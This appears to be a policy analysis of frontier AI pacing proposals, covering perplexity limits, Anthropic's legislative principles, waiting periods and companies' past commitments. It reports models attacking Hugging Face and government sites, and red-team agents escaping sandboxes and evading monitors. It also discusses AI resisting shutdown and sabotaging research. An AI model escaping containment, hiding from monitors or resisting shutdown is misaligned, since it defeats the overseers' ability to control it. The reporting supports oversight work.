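Suppose one company's model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 nats per token (nats are the unit for natural logarithms), and its tokens average 4 bytes, where a byte is roughly one letter of English. That equals 1.15 bits per token, or about 0.29 bits per byte. A second company's model predicts the same text equally well, but its tokens average 5 bytes, so its log-perplexity is 1.0 nats per token. Under a limit of 0.85, the first company would have to stop, while the second would appear to have nothing better than GPT-3.5.

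Regulators could fix this by requiring scores per byte. Differences in what companies train on are harder to allow for. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed snapshot of its own code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. A model trained mostly on code would probably score better on this snapshot than an equally capable model trained mostly on books and conversation. Pachocki likewise writes that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of OpenAI's older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

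Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, also doubts that such scores are comparable, PYMNTS reported. But a month earlier, in October, he told employees that Microsoft had a stronger pretrained model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. Microsoft had privately compared the two, using technical information it had about OpenAI's models. If his claim is right, companies can compare their models when they share enough information, so the objection applies more to the numbers OpenAI has published than to the whole idea.

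InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot check those numbers either, because the test text is internal. Test text is kept secret for a good reason, since a model that has seen it in training will predict it too well. But an independent body could hold the text instead of the company being tested. It could collect unpublished writing and code, run every developer's model on it, and replace the text regularly.

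The graph of OpenAI's scores may also contain errors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) passes on a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokeniser makes longer tokens, the later models are better than their scores suggest. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the much faster improvement the graph shows in 2026 is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and writes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and in smaller part to automation.

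### What the score misses

Perplexity measures pretraining, so it doesn't capture what developers add afterwards. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without improving their scores. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing little difference in score between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, including its reasoning models. He also thinks GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same, although GPT-5.5 was one of the two models behind the sudden jump in cybersecurity skills in April 2026.

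This is the most serious weakness for a limit meant to stop dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's answer is to use perplexity with other evaluations, but it does not explain what should happen when the results conflict. If a model stayed within the perplexity limit but failed a cybersecurity test, a sensible rule would still stop it, but because of the cybersecurity test rather than the perplexity limit.

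Nobody knows how low the log-perplexity of real text can go. The floor is above zero because some text is unpredictable even to an ideal reader. Lowering the score from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only a quarter if it is 0.40. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger leaps in intelligence, so a limit that looked cautious could permit a very large leap.

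Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. He doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and writes that OpenAI may not be testing for it today. So nobody can justify a particular limit by pointing to the danger beyond it. But this uncertainty also weakens the main alternative, testing for dangerous abilities directly, because such tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. Developers can at least treat a falling perplexity score as a warning to expect surprises. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic prefers tests of capability but has not named a concrete alternative.

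Google DeepMind researchers had criticised perplexity on other grounds before OpenAI proposed it as a basis for limits. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models copying strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if a model of a common type can copy some endlessly long string with complete confidence, there are others that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity approaches zero. For example, a model used to long runs of zeros may miss a single 1 at the end. If it gets the first 999 symbols right with near certainty but gives the correct last symbol a probability of only 1%, its log-perplexity is about 0.005, which is nearly perfect even though the copy is wrong. They saw the same pattern in a small model they trained themselves and in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

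They also showed that a more accurate model can score worse. On questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.61. A model that is right 80% of the time but always 99% confident has a worse log-perplexity, 0.93, because the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The first result does little to weaken OpenAI's proposal, which uses the average as a rough guide to general ability, not as proof that any particular answer is right. The second matters more because a limit changes companies' incentives. Researchers have spent years trying to lower perplexity, so a good score has been hard to fake, but a developer close to a limit would benefit from a worse one. It could raise the measured perplexity by making its model's probabilities too extreme, without changing which token the model considers most likely. An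 evaluator with full access could detect and correct this, but a company reporting its own results would face no such check.

Despite these problems, several outside experts welcomed the publication. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to build limits around, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Tenobrus, also of METR but giving a personal view, was unsure it was exactly the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone. Mowshowitz thinks it misses at least half the picture but still wants every frontier developer to publish scores. He would start by comparing each company's new models with its own earlier ones, which avoids most of the problems of comparing companies. That would be enough to show whether progress is speeding up, but not to set a common limit.

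### Would it be easier to limit computing power?

In May 2023, OpenAI suggested a different kind of limit. *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international authority for any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. The authority would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency and could inspect systems and require audits. OpenAI thought tracking computing power and energy use could make the idea workable.

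A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce than one on perplexity. A developer can calculate how much computing power a training run will need before it starts, and outsiders might notice a large data centre from its electricity demand. Only someone with access to the model can measure its perplexity, and only once training is under way.

But computing power is only an input, and developers keep learning to build better models with less of it. Suleyman claimed in an internal meeting that Microsoft's stronger model took a quarter of the computing power that OpenAI had used, though nobody outside the companies has confirmed this. If he is right, a legal limit set at the level of OpenAI's training run would have let Microsoft build the better model with only a quarter of its allowance. It is plausible that training is becoming more efficient, and Tenobrus prefers a perplexity limit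 for this reason. If AI does produce a series of pretraining breakthroughs in 2027, each one would weaken a fixed limit on computing power, while a perplexity limit would account for the gains.

A limit on the total computing power used in training would cover the later stages that perplexity leaves out. Regulators could sensibly use computing power to find large training runs, then judge the resulting models by perplexity and direct tests. Even this combination would miss gains from letting a finished model reason for longer.

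OpenAI's 2023 text also suggested that companies could agree to cap the yearly growth rate of frontier capability. Under such a rule, a company that waited long enough could always continue, even if safety research had made no progress. The limits proposed in November are stricter in principle, because a developer that could not meet the monitoring standard would have to wait indefinitely.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

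Microsoft's approach is more about what kind of superintelligence to build than how much. Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" is meant to keep serving people. In Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*, he says that models must remain aligned with humanity's interests. He also argues that an AI that believes it has rights would be much harder to interrupt or switch off. He criticises Anthropic for describing Claude's moral status and consciousness as deeply uncertain.

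This approach could rule out some designs at any level of capability. For example, it could prohibit a modest chatbot trained to resist being switched off, which a perplexity limit would allow. But "in the service of people" isn't something an inspector can measure. The approach also doesn't address OpenAI's worry about the AI government adviser whose reasoning nobody can follow, since that AI serves people faithfully. The two approaches are compatible, and Suleyman supports regulation and has said it is responsible to debate slowing down.

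### What OpenAI leaves open

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's essay does not specify what the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen if a developer broke it. Pachocki gave no initial limit or starting date either, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

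His next range, 0.68 to 0.70, is the obvious place to start looking for a limit. A limit at 0.70 on OpenAI's scale would leave some room for progress beyond the model at 0.76, while a limit at 0.76 would stop further progress in pretraining at OpenAI almost immediately. But if an ability that people cannot safely monitor appears at 0.73, a limit at 0.70 would come too late. Neither number measures how far a model exceeds people, which is the concern of OpenAI's first principle. An IQ score compares a person with other people, but OpenAI has published no human score on its test text, and how well a person guesses the next token of a program would be a poor measure of their judgement.

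Verification would have to include models that companies use only internally, since a developer could otherwise comply in public and exceed the limit in private. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", and it matters a great deal who makes that judgement. OpenAI complains that it cannot tell how careful its rivals are, and those rivals would be equally unable to judge OpenAI if it reported its own scores from a private test.

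Altman hopes that discussing perplexity will help companies keep their promise in the White House accord to develop common standards. The accord is voluntary, so a developer that exceeded the limit could leave. The makers of open-weight models may never join, and their releases could not be undone. In 2023 OpenAI described an authority that could restrict how companies deploy their systems. The November essay describes no equivalent, although Amodei had published his own plan for legally enforceable rules a few hours earlier.

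## What does Anthropic want the law to require?

Amodei wants regulators to be able to stop a developer that breaks the rules. His plan covers training and internal use as well as release, and would require companies to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

### From a staff letter to a plan for Congress

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Futures Project is a research group that publishes scenarios and policy proposals for advanced AI. The employees did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

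Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports that he also suggested the government might exempt companies from antitrust law so that they could agree on safety standards. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could considerably reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

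Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. President Trump rejected the idea. Anthropic could admit evaluators without anyone's permission, but the other two steps needed government involvement.

Part 2, published on 30 November, therefore sets out five principles for a law. Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing in June, when Anthropic published a framework aimed mainly at the federal government. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework covered developers that had used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. The November principles also apply only to frontier companies, but they cover more of those companies'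 own work.

### Who could block a model?

The first principle is risk assessment. Diario TI reports that developers would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and again before release. They would also have to make serious incidents public. They could give sensitive parts of an assessment to evaluators or regulators without publishing them, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to the plan.

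The summer's incidents are a good argument for starting this early. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the models that attacked Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States had not been released.

But a company can write an assessment and then ignore it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a law could specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with California's law and has its own separate safety policy.

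The second principle, testing and auditing, adds the power to act on assessment results. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and test how well companies protect their weights and technical secrets from theft. Mynavi News reports that regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined administrative procedure. If a model were too good at designing pathogens, for example, a regulator could keep it from customers but let the company use it to develop better filters, or could stop both. Mowshowitz replies that the major companies already test their models and use outside testers, and that what matters is whether the results have consequences. That would depend largely on how the law defined "unacceptable".

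The third principle would require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access close to an employee's. They could come from the government or from private organisations it licenses. Amodei bases this on bank supervision, in which officials examine a bank's internal records instead of relying on what it publishes. He would give regulators, not the evaluators, the power to block. The evaluators would be most useful for finding what a company had left out of its reports.

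Anthropic has been trying this out. In September it promised evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and since mid-October six METR researchers have had access similar to employees', according to Punto Informatico. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI. Outsiders could hardly have learned this without the company's cooperation.

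However, Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence secret for commercial reasons, so the public has to take the estimate partly on trust. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic, like OpenAI, has not given evaluators the full access it promised. A law could help by giving evaluators the right to show a regulator whatever the company won't let them publish.

### A wait before AI builds the next AI

Amodei accepts that companies use AI to help develop new models. He objects to full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no human taking part, and thinks this may become possible soon.

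To prevent this, the fourth principle would make a developer wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for work on safety, security and alignment. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The wait would also give people time to test the new model and stay involved in building the next one.

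Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Staff can use the model for safety and security work during the wait, once the company has approved it for internal use. Amodei admits that 14 days is much less than he wants the law to require.

In an invented example, a company develops a new model every 120 days, and each new model makes its research 1.5 times faster. If staff used the latest model from the first day, they would complete in 120 days what would have taken 180 days at the old speed. With a 90-day wait, they would work at the old speed for 90 days and at the new speed for 30, completing the equivalent of 135 days, which is 25% less than with no wait. With a 14-day wait, they would complete about 4% less.

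The general formula is:

share of work lost = (wait ÷ cycle) × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

The table applies it to a 120-day cycle.

| How much faster the new model makes research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| 1.5 times | 4% | 17% | 25% |
| 3 times | 8% | 33% | 50% |

The more new models speed up research, the more the wait sets a company back. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development therefore have less reason to oppose the rule. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about a similar rule of its own.

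The effect of a wait also depends on how often a company finishes a better model. If it did so every 60 days, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of this research until after its successor was finished. If each model had to help build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait.

The example assumes that the company can't plan around the wait, but it could leave the experiments that need the new model until the end of the cycle. It might also use an unfinished version before the wait begins, since Anthropic's own 14-day wait starts only when training ends. A law would have to cover unfinished versions, and define "significantly more capable" so that a company couldn't avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement into several small ones.

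The exception for safety work could be the hardest part to enforce. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, because most research will probably involve both. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for research. Embedded evaluators could at least see what staff were using the model for.

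### Safety standards tied to capability

Under the fifth principle, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security standards a model must meet at each one. Amodei suggests CAISI, the AI safety body at the US standards institute, NIST. The agency could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a threshold without meeting the standards.

This goes further than blocking models that fail a safety test. Under the testing principle, regulators would need to conclude that a model posed an unacceptable risk before blocking it. Under this proposal, a very capable model could be blocked because its safeguards were below the standard, even if nobody had shown an imminent danger. The developer would have to show that it was ready.

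Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He doesn't propose any thresholds, though he welcomes OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick. Blocking training is also hard in practice, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be before training it. The agency would have to rely on forecasts or inspect the model at intervals during training, and inspecting it seems much safer.

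The five principles would mostly set a minimum. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, although a draft bill from Anthropic that became known in October would have overridden state laws. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. This liability would give them a reason to go beyond the minimum, but paying damages would do little good after a catastrophe.

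### What Anthropic has done without a law

Anthropic has taken voluntary steps under each principle. The table sets them beside the proposed law.

| Principle | Proposed law | Anthropic's own step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before training, internal use and release | Assessments before more powerful training runs, approved by a senior safety official |
| Testing and auditing | By government or licensed testers, with power to block | Work with METR, CAISSI and Britain's AI Security Institute |
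| Embedded evaluators | At every frontier company | Six METR researchers since mid-October |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Standards tied to capability | Regulators block models without matching safeguards | Pretraining of the next model delayed; some releases held back until the company detects misuse better |

Anthropic will extend the six-week delay to pretraining if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but smaller research projects continue. The company had decided on a delay before Amodei wrote about it. According to Freedom Bunker's highly critical article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus in late October that it had postponed pretraining for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft.

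Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November. The delay also has no immediate effect on customers. *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept releasing frontier models since September. Both companies say they meant to slow their work, not stop it.

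Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams (inference means running finished models) to safety and security work. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is moving more than 100 others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that over 100 have already moved. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers that few people can access.

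Moving staff could do more for safety than a short delay, because it slows work on capabilities and speeds up work on safeguards. However, Anthropic can move them back at any time.

### Are the proposed limits strong enough?

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, thinks the proposed waits are too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today", as quoted by Common Dreams.

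The invented example supports him on the initial wait. Even with a 90-day wait, the company does the equivalent of 135 days' work in 120 days, so it still works faster than before. It would finish its next model after 150 days instead of 120. If every generation followed the same pattern, gaining a year would take about twelve generations. In September, Amodei hoped for a year or two.

Amodei's plan would also let the agency lengthen the wait and, if a model's safeguards were not good enough, block the model for as long as necessary. So Yoon's criticism applies fully only if the agency fails to use these powers. That could easily happen, since the agency would be acting against some of the richest companies in the world and might depend on them for much of its information.

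The AI Futures Project wrote its own plan the week after the staff letter. It offers four options and would start with the simplest, a temporary pause in development. The government could impose the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. It could then let development resume under one of two limits, described below, and might eventually move to a cap on risk.

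One limit would divide up companies' computing power, for example by requiring them to use 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish almost all the code and results from that work. A company could still use the safety share to make models more capable, but it would then be sharing its discoveries with competitors.

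The other limit is a stricter version of Amodei's waiting period, at least three times as long as his initial wait. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If a company finished a new model every 120 days, its researchers would always be using one that was two or three generations old. This would delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own aims. The public would also probably get each model before the company used it to build others, whereas insiders usually get access first.

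Under the cap on risk, independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe. The group's example is a limit of about 1% per company per month. It calls this "enormously high", and notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The 1% comes from a guess that full-speed development would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which regulation might reduce to 40%. Nobody can measure such probabilities reliably, so the figures are better evidence of the researchers' worry than of the actual risk.

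Everyone in the group would slow development sharply once companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Their median estimates for when companies will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down as sharply now, but all would start with moderate trials.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, have a more basic objection to Amodei's approach. They argue that deciding model by model will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Companies could then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

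This is a serious problem for safety tests, and official approval could make it worse by reassuring customers and discouraging further checks. The objection also applies to their own organisation's cap on risk, and the organisation accepts that companies would pressure the assessors. The objection is weaker for a fixed wait, which a regulator can apply to any significantly more capable model without deciding whether it is dangerous.

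Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible or how he would find out that he was wrong. Without those explanations, Amodei's promise to stop is hard to rely on.

### Why not ban superintelligence?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff and argues that slowing down is not enough.

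If no one can tell in advance which model will escape human control, it is reasonable to stop well before building one that does. But a permanent ban would be harder to apply than the temporary pause, because it needs a test for superintelligence and would face some of the same measurement problems as Amodei's thresholds.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because AI could bring great benefits and he believes it can be developed safely. He also fears that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first, but this is a weaker argument against a pause that every country joins. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support such a pause. If he wouldn't, the disagreement is about whether the benefits are worth the remaining risk, rather than about China.

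### Would a slowdown help China?

Other opponents think Amodei is asking for too much. Zuckerberg responded to the September essay by telling AI companies to police themselves without seeking permission or forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. If each company controlled its own models well, a common slowdown would be unnecessary. Amodei replies that a single company that failed to control its models could endanger everyone, so compliance should be compulsory. That is a convincing argument for common safety rules, but it doesn't establish how far development needs to slow down.

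An American law would also not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, and on at least one index the gap is very small. He argues that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he wants the United States to slow China down by tightening controls on chip exports and limiting Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier AI.

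The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if they stopped completely. Chinese developers progress partly by training on the outputs of American models and using methods discovered in America, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. The group argues that faster progress is of little use if China can steal the results. A company that spent the extra time protecting its weights might have a longer effective lead. These estimates are uncertain, but they make a short wait much easier to defend than an indefinite pause by the United States alone.

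Coordination with China would reduce the problem further. China's foreign ministry responded to the September essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials have some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei asks for their cooperation while trying to restrict their access to chips. Even so, the two governments have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

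Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which could improve the chances of a law on AI development. But Punto Informatico points out that Trump can veto it, and he replied to Amodei in September that "whoever wins AI wins".

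## Have companies kept their earlier commitments?

Until Congress passes a law, most limits on frontier developers in the United States are the developers' own promises. Their record on earlier promises is some guide to how reliable the new ones are.

Outsiders can check a commitment if it specifies an action and a deadline or trigger, and if they can see evidence of whether the company followed through. They could check a promise to publish biological test results before releasing any new model, but not a promise to prioritise safety research, because a company could halve its safety staff and still claim to have kept it.

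A company breaks a promise if the deadline or trigger arrives and it doesn't act. It openly revises a promise if it announces the change before then. Some promises are too vague for anyone to tell what would count as keeping them.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July and September 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights, sharing information about risks and reporting publicly on what their models can do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the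 whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, Nvidia scored 50%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

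A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and some companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But at least one company had published evidence for each security indicator, so the others could probably have said more.

Some high scores are also less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those without audio or image models automatically got full marks. On protecting children, Meta got credit for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment was too vague for a stricter test.

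The July 2023 version also had a weak trigger, since it applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. A company that never caught up with GPT-4 could sign without having any model the promises covered. The September version applied instead to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

The study can't establish whether signing changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. For example, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them.

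At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, made a promise that was easier to check. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Only twelve companies had published one by late 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had missed the deadline. Stelling and colleagues also gave those frameworks low scores, which shows the limits of a checkable promise, since a company could keep this one by publishing a poor framework on time.

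### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

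Altman's April 2026 principles contain no promise to step aside and don't mention the Charter. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That is a reasonable reading of the company's intentions, since the new principles give little reason to think OpenAI would act on the Charter. But OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the promise. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, and the principles do not say that they replace it.

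It is also hard to tell whether the condition for OpenAI's promise has ever been met. The Charter names no one to estimate the odds or decide which projects count as safety-conscious. It seems to be written for a single project pulling ahead, but several companies could each have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and then it would be unclear who should assist whom. OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic. Desmarais reports that in February 2026 OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War after Anthropic had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its AI. But competing with Anthropic breaks the promise only if Anthropic was close to AGI, ahead of OpenAI and safety-conscious enough to qualify, and OpenAI could dispute any of those.

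The promise is therefore too vague to test, and OpenAI has made its status less clear by leaving both documents in place. Altman has pledged to be transparent about such changes, but OpenAI has not said whether it would still step aside.

OpenAI has changed important wording quietly before. Its 2023 mission statement said that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". In Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, a scholar of nonprofit accountability describes finding the deletion in a tax form released in November 2025. OpenAI's Charter still includes the phrase "safe and beneficial AGI", so the deletion doesn't prove that the company abandoned safety, but outsiders should not need to compare tax forms to learn about it. A clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was reached appeared to lapse in April 2026,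 and the programmer Willison (2026) also had to trace its history through old pages on OpenAI's website.

### Twenty per cent of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it close to the promised 20%. Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, but did not say how much computing power the team had received.

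The promise can be read in at least two ways. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and has 1,000 by July 2027. Read literally, the promise was for 20 units in total, or 2% of what the company would have in 2027. Many people understood it as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power each year, which would be far more.

Read literally, OpenAI's promise isn't due until July 2027, and alignment work done by other teams could count toward it. But OpenAI made the promise to a particular team, which no longer exists. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI refused that team's requests for computing power and so broke the promise in substance. OpenAI could refute this by publishing how much computing power it has spent on alignment since 2023.

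### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet its own safety requirements. This commitment was much easier to test than those in OpenAI's Charter. The policy set out safety levels and the safeguards each one required, although Anthropic itself judged which level a model had reached.

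Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3 of its policy, from February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones could set the pace.

Anthropic revised the promise openly by publishing a new version. Critics can fairly reply that a pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage, and that a company that drops the pledge as competition grows gets credit for it without ever accepting that disadvantage. Anthropic's defence is also sensible, because stopping alone might have achieved little if its safety requirements depended on other developers taking similar care and they didn't. The weakness was in the original pledge, which did not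 make clear enough that it depended on what competitors did.

The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. Signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set, and the agreement made no exception for a company without a lead.

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still delayed its next pretraining run, which shows that a company can act cautiously without a promise. But in 2023 outsiders could tell when Anthropic had said it would stop, and now the decision depends much more on how Anthropic views its rivals.

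### How OpenAI paused and resumed

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence that a company will make real sacrifices for safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the August slowdown, so the company was acting partly on a written promise. But the Hugging Face break-in prompted the broader measures. Straight after it, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

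Before starting its largest planned training run, OpenAI used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". But it had not said in advance how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met a standard or simply become more comfortable.

When OpenAI paused training again in September, it said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after the company had blocked internet access and tested its defences.

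For those tests, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Its developers had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training.

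OpenAI did more than wait 11 days. The tests found routes that a model in training might have used, and other companies that rely on Brotli also benefited. But OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that take some skill to exploit.

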